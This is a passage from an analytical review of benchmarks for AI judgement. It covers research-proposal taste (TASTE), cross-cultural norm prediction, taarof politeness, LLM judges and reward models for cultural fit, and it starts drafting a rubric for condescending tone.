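Baig and colleagues split the raters into pairs and compared each rater with the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard that rater's conversation. This was a good design, because people who have just talked something over tend to agree about it even if their judgement hasn't improved.

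For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a comparison only if one rater had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That rater's preference became the correct answer. Because the raters gave scores, proposals for different questions could be compared, so a proposal with a 4 on one question beats a proposal with a 2 on another. These rules gave 166 pairs. A few proposals appeared in many pairs, so the researchers capped each at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74.

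### What each step did to agreement

The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which a rater from the other pair made the same choice. Guessing would give 50%. Every row except the last covers only proposals for the same question.

| Comparisons included | Agreement | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Solo scores, any confidence | 53% | 328 |
| Solo scores, strong confidence | 59% | 70 |
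| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 285 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 58 |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Final test | 77% | 85 |

Baig and colleagues correctly say that discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 53% before it and 49% after. Where raters had medium confidence, agreement fell from 49% to 42%, perhaps because partners talked each other into views that the other pair didn't share. Agreement rose only among the confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and with 70 comparisons in one group and 58 in the other, that difference could easily be luck.

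Baig and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that discussion still helped. When they averaged the two partners' solo scores, agreement was 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something that averaging does not. Agreement also rose for all seven raters who had any confident judgements left after discussion, but most of them had very few. One rater reached 50% by matching on one comparison out of two. Rater R1 supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and R1's agreement rose from 59% to 62%.

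The evidence that agreement rises with the score gap is stronger. For proposals on the same question, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, but this rise is based on 18 comparisons. For proposals on different questions, it rose from 64% to 79%, and the higher figure is based on 135 comparisons. One would expect this, because if one researcher sees a large difference between two proposals, another will usually see at least a small one in the same direction.

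For many of the final 92 pairs, no other rater had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues improvised a measure of agreement. For each proposal, they took a score at random from the two raters who had not discussed it with the label's author, then checked which proposal's score was higher. Seven pairs produced only ties, and agreement on the remaining 85 was 77%. They think this slightly understates agreement, since one person's 3 may be another person's 4. In a summary of the paper, they also report the more usual measure, which covers only the 50 pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals. Agreement on those pairs was 83%.

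These figures may also be too high. Baig and colleagues used the same ratings to justify their filters and to measure agreement, so the 77% may partly reflect filters that happened to suit this batch. They also collected ratings on another 24 questions but left them out of the main dataset because agreement was much lower. The proposals for those questions came from a slightly different process, and only four of the researchers took part, so the ratings may have been worse. But excluding data because raters disagree raises measured agreement whatever the cause of the disagreement. Applying the same filters to new ratings would show whether agreement stays near 77%.

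Low agreement can also make a comparison look more informative than it is. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones, without any discussion or confidence ratings. The AI proposals won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with each other only about half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI proposals were as good as the human ones, because raters who choose almost at random will produce a draw even if one side is much better. Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise.

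### Why the researchers disagreed

Recordings of the discussions suggest some reasons for the low agreement. Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
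| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or not knowing the literature. Khurana and colleagues would call these errors, and a partner can correct them in a minute by pointing to the relevant sentence or paper. About another tenth came from unclear writing in the proposals.

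The largest group is harder to classify. Two researchers who differ over whether a technique will generalise are disagreeing about a fact that an experiment could settle. But before anyone runs the experiment, a good sense of what will work is much of what people mean by research taste. Baig and colleagues recommend giving raters proposals from their own narrow specialities, which should reduce this kind of disagreement but would do less for the 21% who weighed the criteria differently.

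In one such case, R1 preferred a proposal to check whether attacks that get past a model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest first step. R1's partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. After talking, both kept their original rankings, although R1 now gave the two proposals equal scores. Neither could point out a mistake by the other. The discussion made their reasons clear, which is useful to a developer even when the scores hardly change.

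### How well a perfect judge would score

A disagreement between raters means that at least one of them failed to pick the better proposal, if there was one. So the agreement rate gives a rough idea of how many errors the answer key contains. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and two raters each pick it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

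q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

The solution above one half is q = 0.87. One of the two raters wrote the answer key, so the key is wrong on about 13% of the pairs, and a judge with perfect taste would score 87%. By the same reasoning, a model that scores 60% is right about 64% of the time, because the wrong labels move its score towards 50%.

If the true agreement is 83%, the best possible score rises to about 91%. For the unfiltered solo scores, with 53% agreement, the best possible score would be about 62%. A test built from those scores could barely separate a perfect judge from a poor one, which is a strong argument for some filtering.

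These figures depend on assumptions that are only roughly true. The labels came from confident judgements, while the raters who checked them could have any level of confidence, so the labels may be more accurate than the checks. If the labels were right 95% of the time and the checks 80%, they would also agree on 77% of pairs, and a perfect judge would score 95%. But the raters all came through two organisations in a small field, MATS and Constellation. If they share a mistaken enthusiasm for some kind of project, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and a judge with better taste than the panel will be marked down for disagreeing with them.

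The calculation also assumes that one proposal in each pair is better than the other. If Graham is right that quality is only a partial order, neither proposal is better in some pairs, though this is probably less common among pairs that a confident rater scored two points apart.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave each model two proposals and the raters' instructions, and asked it to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5, with an average of about 52%.

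With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been roughly an even chance that at least one of them got 55 of the 92 pairs (60%) right.

A larger test would settle whether such a model is guessing. To have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 60% from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs has to be

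n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

Here 1.96 is the cut-off for significance in standard errors, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. The 0.5 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer at 50% and 60% accuracy, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. With only 92 pairs, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would be statistically indistinguishable from guessing about half the time. The formula requires independent pairs, but many pairs in TASTE share a proposal, so in practice the test would need more pairs than the formula gives.

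The best evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing is that its score rose with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works on a question before it answers. It scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. When it had to score each proposal without seeing the other, it rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. Unlike the models, the researchers had discussed each proposal with a colleague before settling on a score, and more time to reason is at best a rough substitute for that discussion.

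Other changes to the set-up moved the scores about as much, and not always in the same direction. Without the raters' instructions, Fable 5 fell from 60% to 46%. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own preference rather than to predict someone else's, Fable 5 stayed at 60% but Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. A developer who had used only that wording would have ranked Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5, but the intervals are so wide that the order of the models means very little.

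Examples had mixed effects too. Baig and colleagues gave the models the researchers' scores and comments on 30 of the questions, then tested them on pairs from the remaining questions. Adding these examples to the instructions raised Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 59% to 66%, the highest score in any of these comparisons, but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%.

The models' written explanations suggest how they used the examples. In one, the model noted that R1 gives mostly 3s and marks down ideas that rely on synthetic data, and chose accordingly. Baig and colleagues regard this as a crude shortcut. It is not research judgement, but the model's task was to predict R1's score, and it was sensible to use R1's habits for that. The problem is that the labels reflect both the quality of the proposals and the habits of one person.

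The order of the two proposals also affected the answers, as it often does with model judges. Swapping them changed Fable 5's stated probability by about 4 points on average and Qwen3.7-Max's by 25. Part of Qwen's shift is inconsistency, because its answer also moved by 16 points when it was asked the same thing twice in the same order. All the main scores average over both orders, but the models whose answers shifted most still tended to score lower.

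The most instructive errors came on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 31% on these, against 69% on the other 74 pairs. The models were told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but about 42% of their explanations on these pairs relied mainly on that, compared with 5% on the rest. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average score of five leading models on the 18 pairs rose from 29% to 47%, which is still no better than guessing. The number of pairs is tiny, but 16 of the 19 models improved.

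The models may have identified newer proposals, which the researchers valued, but given newness little weight in their own choices. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or newer. The models' own preferences followed their judgements of importance closely (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' labels hardly did (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as newer (0.36 to 0.51), while the models' own preferences were almost unrelated to newness.

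Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 51% and 48%, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks. That ability does not seem to guarantee good judgement of proposals. With 92 pairs, guessing remains a plausible explanation for a score below 50% until the score falls to about 39%. A model that reliably scores below chance has detected a real difference between the proposals but tends to choose the ones the researchers rejected, much as the models did when they rewarded proposals for answering the question.

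### What the filters remove

After discussion, the researchers had expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question, but only 19 passed the filters for confidence and score gap. About 72% of all scores were 2s and 3s, so a two-point gap was bound to be rare.

Baig and colleagues deliberately sought cases where people agree. This makes the answer key less ambiguous, but it also changes what TASTE measures. A model that does well can distinguish a proposal that someone thinks is strong from one that the same person thinks is weak, whereas people who select projects spend much of their time choosing between proposals of similar quality. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. TASTE tests the kind of skill needed to recognise the last-placed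 proposal as weak, but not the kind needed to decide whether the other belongs in 37th place or 25th.

A phone company that filtered its editors' verdicts on condolence letters in the same way would have a similar problem. The test would keep pairs in which one letter has a smiling emoji, but would probably lose pairs of decent letters in which one is slightly warmer and the other slightly clearer. A company whose model already avoids emoji needs help with the second kind of choice. Where good judges have no firm preference, forcing them to choose adds only noise. But the filter does not distinguish pairs with no right answer from pairs whose right answer is difficult to judge.

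Repeated proposals are another problem. In the 166 pairs that passed the filters, one proposal appeared 40 times and another 36 times. Even after the cap, four proposals appear ten times each, so 40 of the 92 pairs depend on how a model rates just four texts. A model that happens to rate the right one highly gains up to ten marks. When Baig and colleagues removed those 40 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, fell from 56% to 40%. Fable 5 scored 62% on the remaining 52 pairs, and the researchers' agreement dropped to about 70%. A gap of eight points on 52 pairs could be due to chance, so the finding that researchers outperform the best model depends a good deal on the four repeated proposals.

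Baig and colleagues say the cap of ten is a judgement call and invite other users to set it differently. They also checked whether their choice of which pairs to drop had inflated agreement. When they dropped pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%.

Each label is also one person's opinion. R1 supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another researcher supplied 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. Filtering by confidence favours confident people, and the data don't show that they are better judges. Baig and colleagues answer that the cap reduced R1's share of the labels from 66% to 41%, and that a wider range of researchers checked the labels. They accept that ten people may not represent the field.

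The checking did not change any labels, however. On 16 of the 92 pairs, the other raters' scores mostly favoured the proposal marked as worse in the answer key, so a model that chose the majority's preference would be marked wrong. Fable 5 matched the key on 9 of these 16 pairs (56%) and on 64% of the 63 pairs where the other raters supported the label, so removing the disputed labels would raise its score only slightly.

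A developer who repeats the exercise could base each label on all four raters and keep the close calls as a separate set. A model could then predict how the raters would split on the close calls instead of picking a winner, as Khurana and colleagues recommend for questions where people hold different valid views. Baig and colleagues offer their full ratings to AI safety researchers on request, so those researchers could try this without recruiting a new panel.

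## Testing fit to the situation and the culture

To test a model's judgment of appropriateness, a developer can survey the public and check whether the model predicts the answers. An answer key for research taste has to come from experts, who are few and often disagree.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well GPT-4.5 could estimate Americans' average ratings of the appropriateness of 555 everyday scenarios. Each scenario paired one of 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting or talking on the phone, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. In May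 2025, Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired, to estimate each scenario's average rating five times, and averaged its answers.

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages (R² = 0.89) and were off by 0.68 points on average. Strimling and colleagues also found that each of the 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the group averages than GPT-4.5's estimates were. In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models.

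| Model | Average error in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest R², 0.91, despite a larger average error than GPT-4.5. Its estimates followed the differences between scenarios more closely but were further from the exact human figures. Following the differences matters more for choosing between two possible replies.

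The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. All four overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the movies by 1.5 to 3 points, and underestimated mumbling there by 2 to 3. Three of the four rated reading in church far too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants pictured people reading hymns and scripture in church, and that mumbling, though it sounds bad in general, is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

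A little of this overlap is an artefact, because Strimling and colleagues compared every model with the same human averages, and each average has a chance error, typically about 0.3 points. By a rough calculation, these errors would produce correlations of only about 0.1, so most of the overlap is real. A developer who checks one model's judgements of manners against those of two others will therefore miss some of the mistakes.

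### Why a good guess at the average beats everybody

This result doesn't show that GPT-4.5 had better social judgement than the 555 participants, because they gave their own opinions and weren't trying to guess the average. Each opinion is the group average plus a personal deviation, and participants lose points for that deviation. A predictor that has learned the average doesn't lose points this way.

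Suppose three people and a model rate three scenarios:

| | Eating on a bus | Singing in a park | Talking in a lift | Average distance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Cal | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Group average | 5 | 6 | 6 | |
| Model | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1.0 |

In every scenario, one of the three people matches the group average exactly and the model misses it by a point. The model is still closer to the average overall than any of them, because each person has strong views about another scenario. Ana gave eating on a bus a 2 because she minds it more than Ben and Cal do, not because she made an error.

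The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large this effect was. The typical standard error of 0.32 with 40 raters implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a typical person would have been about 1.6 points from the average. The average of n other people's ratings would have been off by about

0.8 × √(4/n + 0.1)

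where 4 is the variance of individual ratings and 0.1 is the squared chance error in the survey's own average. This equals GPT-4.5's 0.68 when n is between 6 and 7. So GPT-4.5 predicted the norm about as well as a panel of six or seven random Americans would have, and Claude Sonnet 4 about as well as a panel of four. A free panel of six is useful to a developer, but it is a much smaller achievement than outdoing 555 people.

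Strimling and colleagues recognize that the two tasks differ, but argue that the comparison is still fair because a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of a shared norm than a personal preference. This argument has some merit, since Ana may well think that most people share her dislike. But if someone asked her to predict the average, she could allow for being stricter than her friends, which the survey gave her no reason to do. Strimling and colleagues suggest that future studies give people and models the same prediction task, which would make the comparison fair.

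A model that predicts norms perfectly might still write badly. Each survey item names the behaviour and the situation, so the model only has to give a rating. To answer the bereaved phone customer, it has to identify which norms apply and then choose among many possible sentences. It could correctly predict that people would rate a smiling emoji in a condolence letter as inappropriate, and still begin its own letter with one. If appropriateness is pattern completion, as Leibo and colleagues propose, then rating a letter and writing one involve completing different patterns, so skill at rating does not guarantee skill at writing.

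### Norms in ninety societies

All the raters in that study were American. In September 2026, three of the same researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, published *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, which tested whether models can also predict how norms differ between countries. It used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies, answering in their local languages, rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The scenarios combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. Four models estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society.

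Within a society, the models' estimates correlated well with the survey, averaging 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. The models were much worse at estimating the differences between societies.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Correlation with the survey across societies | Respondents it beat, average society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 55% |
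| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 58% |

The last column shows that a model trying to predict the average can still be less accurate than some individuals if its predictions aren't close enough. GPT-5 beat about 99% of the Americans in the earlier study but no more than 94% of respondents in any of these 90 societies. The surveys differ in their scenarios, scales and participants, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. In the later study, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did and exaggerated the gap between good and bad behaviour within a society.

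The first column is the main finding of Eriksson and colleagues: the models understate the differences between societies by more than half. That sounds like a fault to correct, but a predictor that knows little about a country is right to stay near the worldwide average. Suppose a predictor has the worldwide average for each scenario and adjusts it for each society. Compared with making no adjustments, its squared error is

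1 + c² − 2rc

where c is the spread in the first column and r is the correlation in the second. The error is smallest when c equals r. For GPT-5, c is 0.49 and r only 0.27, so its estimates differ less between societies than the real norms do, but more than its knowledge justifies. Its adjustments would remove about 2% of the squared error. The figure is also about 2% for GPT-5.4, about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and zero for Claude Opus 4.6. These numbers are rough, because they treat averages over 150 scenarios as if they described each one. But they suggest that pushing a model to show larger cultural differences would make it less accurate unless it also learned where the differences lie.

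The models' accuracy varied widely by behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 across societies for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviour that respondents called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences over vulgarity, so more of those differences appear in the training data. The study covered only 15 behaviours, so this explanation remains a guess. The pattern is still discouraging for a company that writes to customers, because its letters involve ordinary behaviour, on which the models generally did worse.

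The models also seemed less accurate for countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, with correlations between score and error from −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this link disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings were spread. The spread may partly reflect how people use rating scales. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale while Americans readily gave high scores. If respondents in some countries avoid the extremes, a model may get their ratings wrong even when it is right about what they consider appropriate.

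Scale use can't explain every failure, however. The survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the four models reproduced the differences it found between the two countries.

When Eriksson and colleagues left the country out of the question, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But these default ratings were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in how closely its survey answers matched the default ratings.

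Writing the question in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The differences between societies also grew, but they weren't always much more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's spread doubled from 0.41 to 0.82 of the real spread, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Eriksson and colleagues also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using a country's own language brought the differences closer to the survey for two of the four models, but neither improvement was larger than its standard error.

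Norms also change over time, and the models were mostly poor at estimating how. An earlier survey, from about 2000, covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the societies. Eriksson and colleagues had the models estimate the ratings for today and for twenty years ago. Assuming that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right 65% of the time, and the other three models scored between 46% and 52%.

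The survey is an imperfect benchmark because about 70% of respondents in the average society were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. The sampling probably doesn't explain why the models did badly, since the students' averages were almost identical to the overall averages, and telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers hardly helped. Two of the models also ran without the extra reasoning they can do before answering, so these results might understate their ability.

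### Taarof, or when the polite reply is wrong

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests models on written replies, which are closer to conversation than numbers on a scale. The replies are for situations that call for taarof, the ritual politeness of Iran. People who practise taarof turn down offers they mean to accept, play down compliments and insist on paying bills. For example, a taxi driver may tell a passenger that the ride is free. Custom requires the passenger to insist on paying, so a passenger who thanks him warmly and gets out has taken the offer too literally.

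The researchers built 450 role-play scenarios, each with a place, two roles, some background and an opening line. They took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed the result. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, the chief executive would offend them by declining it. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply met the written expectation. Its judgements matched theirs on 94% of the 50 replies they labelled by hand.

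They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, in three groups of eleven. Heritage speakers are people who learned Persian through their families, usually outside Iran.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. The five models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, which newer models have long since replaced, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. The two columns are still a good design because a model that is always direct will do well in the second and badly in the first, which a single overall score would hide. An overall score would also reward a model for performing taarof everywhere. Such a model could score about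 70%, while the five tested scored between 52% and 56%.

Native speakers showed the expected behaviour 82% of the time. Some may have made mistakes, but custom probably also allows more than one reply in some of these situations. A model that scored far above 82% would be matching the researchers' sources more closely than Iranians do.

A reply can score well for politeness without fitting the culture. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness, on the replies of Llama 3, a small open model. It rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met expectations where custom called for taarof. In most of the failures, the model did something an English speaker would consider courteous, such as accepting an offer at once, thanking someone for a compliment or making a request directly.

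In some of the failures, the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Local languages had a far smaller effect on the survey estimates. One possible reason is that taarof relies on set phrases, which a model readily produces when writing in Persian but not in English. Including twelve worked examples in the prompt also raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6% on a separate set of test scenarios. A developer who sees a low score should therefore try another language and a few examples before concluding that the model never learned the custom.

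Replies could also be correct for the wrong reason. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men. In one reply, it insisted on paying a woman's restaurant bill because that was the man's job, although nobody had told it that it was playing a man. The custom requires insisting regardless of the other person's gender. GPT-4 checked only whether the behaviour matched the expectation, so a reply like this could pass.

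The test also stops after a single reply, while real taarof goes on for several rounds. A guest's first refusal of tea is polite, but by the fifth the guest probably doesn't want any. A model that never learned when to give in could still do well on the test.

### When model judges score cultural fit

The taarof judge could compare each reply with a written expectation. Judging is harder when the judge must supply the cultural knowledge. For *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025), seven small open models rewrote American school maths problems for Indian readers. One rewrite changed Billy selling DVDs on a Tuesday to Rohan selling CDs on Diwali. The name and the festival are Indian, but selling CDs has no particular connection with Diwali.

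Five raters from different parts of India scored the cultural relevance of 50 rewritten problems from each model on a scale of 0 to 5. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, also acted as judges. Sahoo and colleagues calculated a simpler score as well, the share of replacement words that appear in their list of about 8,800 Indian foods, festivals, names and other items.

| Model that rewrote the problems | Indian raters | Llama judge | Mistral judge | Replacements found in the list |
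|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.25 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.53 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.32 | 3.07 | 3.29 | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.24 | 3.56 | 3.35 | 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.98 | 3.40 | 3.17 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.93 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.21 | 93% |

The judges' averages were 0.5 to 2.5 points above the raters', and because the gap varied, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. The Mistral judge gave every model between 3.17 and 3.35, including the one the raters considered hopeless, so its scores are almost useless for telling which model did better. Both judges ranked Mistral 7B first, while the raters ranked it fourth.

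Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the judges gave too much credit for swapped names, but they didn't test this. The judges' instructions set the score for a rewrite that changes only the names at 2, and the average scores were nearly all above 3. If swapped names explain the high scores, the judges also didn't follow their instructions. Having the judges score problems in which only the names had changed would settle the question.

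The word list gives better evidence that surface changes mislead. The smallest of the seven models had the highest share of recognised Indian items, 93%, but the raters gave it by far the lowest score. Filling a text with Indian words evidently doesn't make it suit Indian readers, and a developer who relied on the list would have picked the lowest-rated model.

The raters were also an imperfect standard. Their agreement was modest, with kappas between 0.21 and 0.59, and their scoring guide was confusing. Its example of a score of 2 is a problem with only the names changed, and so is its example of a 5, apparently because nothing else in the second problem needed changing.

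Automatic scoring worked much better in *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026), which tests whether models can explain norms and also label behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. Ten models answered questions from four collections of cultural scenarios, and GPT-5 scored their explanations. The criteria included whether an explanation covered every essential part of the norm and whether it addressed the particular subgroup in the scenario, such as a religious or ethnic minority.

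Three trained annotators scored 400 of the same answers. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. GPT-5 and the annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct overall with a kappa of 0.79, close to the annotators' 0.82 among themselves. Vo and Koyejo examined the 78 answers on which GPT-5 and the annotators differed most. The biggest group, 38%, involved fine distinctions between subgroups. In another 24%, GPT-5 had mistaken length for coherence. Correcting for length raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81.

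Two differences between CURE and DIWALI could explain the contrast. CURE's judge, GPT-5, is a far stronger model than the two DIWALI judges, and it had more help. To judge coverage, for instance, it received the written norm and only had to check whether the explanation included it. Giving GPT-5 the Indian maths problems with no reference would show how much of its success came from that help.

CURE's scenarios come from as many as 145 countries. Three annotators can't know the manners of all of them, so they too must have relied on the written norms. Their agreement with GPT-5 therefore shows only that they and the model applied the norms in the same way. If a norm is out of date or belongs to only part of a country, they will agree on the wrong answer.

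Oh and colleagues object to fixed reference answers because scoring against a single correct answer penalises other replies that the culture would accept. They also point out that tests labelled "cultural" leave out many tasks that depend on culture. In Korea, a professional email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. An evaluator who values brevity would cut that line, and might not see the email as a cultural test.

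### Reward models

Judges' mistakes matter more when their scores are used to train models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on ten cultures, each with its own language. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts about everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the one culturally suitable reply out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

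Qwen3-235B, a general language model used as a judge, scored highest, at 76.5%. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, scored 73.0%. Both scores are well above guessing. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest. The wrong replies may have been easier to spot than real mistakes, because Zhang and colleagues produced them by giving language models background about the wrong culture. A real reply is more likely to suit the culture but not the occasion.

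Zhang and colleagues edited replies about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture to find out what the scores depended on. One edit changed the cultural content but kept the labels that named the culture. The other three kept the content but removed the labels, translated the reply or rephrased it. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first edit and hardly at all after the others. Only the three strongest of the ten models in this test showed this pattern. The other seven models' scores changed more in response to labels, language and wording than to whether the content was right.

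Language is an odd thing to count as superficial, though. A customer who writes in Arabic and gets an answer in Chinese has good reason to complain, and a reward model should give that answer a lower score. The reactions to missing labels and rephrasing are better evidence of a shortcut.

CARB scores predicted the results of training. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model, then gave the copies three tests of cultural knowledge and fit. The reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the test results, while their scores on M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated from English, accounted for less than 10%. GPT-4o graded two of the three tests, so part of what CARB scores predict may be GPT-4o's grading rather than cultural knowledge or fit.

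Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to write out criteria for the relevant culture before choosing a reply. This raised a small model's score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. A rival method reached 75.5% when they retrained it under comparable conditions, so most of the gain probably came from the training data and only about three points from the new method. Some of that data was their own, and if they made its wrong replies in the same way as CARB's, the model may partly have learned to recognise text written for the wrong culture. A harder test would use replies by local writers, with faults that local readers had picked out.

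## Writing criteria for tone

When a customer complains that a chatbot "talks down to me", the developer learns that something is wrong with its tone, but not what to look for in other replies. A written criterion lets raters or a model judge check thousands of replies for the same fault. To write one, the developer names the dimension of tone to be scored, describes each score level, adds examples, has several people apply the draft, and revises it where they disagree.

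### A criterion for condescension

Suppose a customer writes to the phone company: "I am my father's executor and have attached the grant of probate. Do his accounts have anything left to pay?" A first draft of the criterion might be "How condescending is the reply, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very)?" Raters will apply this inconsistently. "I know how hard this must be" sounds kind to one rater and patronising to another, and a third rater, annoyed by mistakes, gives a 3 to every reply that contains one.

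Naming the dimension properly means settling what counts. A reply could count as condescending if it treats the customer as less able or less informed than the message gives reason to think. Coldness and factual errors are then separate faults with their own criteria. The definition also gives raters something to check, because they can look at what the customer wrote. The levels and examples might be these:

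| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fits the knowledge and ability that the message shows | "Yes, £12 on the mobile account. The landline account is clear." |
| 1 | Explains something the customer evidently knows | "Yes, £12 on the mobile account, which means that someone still has to pay this amount. The landline account is clear." |
| 2 | Praises or reassures the customer over something routine | "Well done for sending the right form! There is £12 to pay on the mobile account. The landline account is clear." |
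| 3 | Suggests that the customer can't understand or decide | "Bills can be confusing, so do ask someone to help you. There is £12 to pay on the mobile account. The landline account is clear." |

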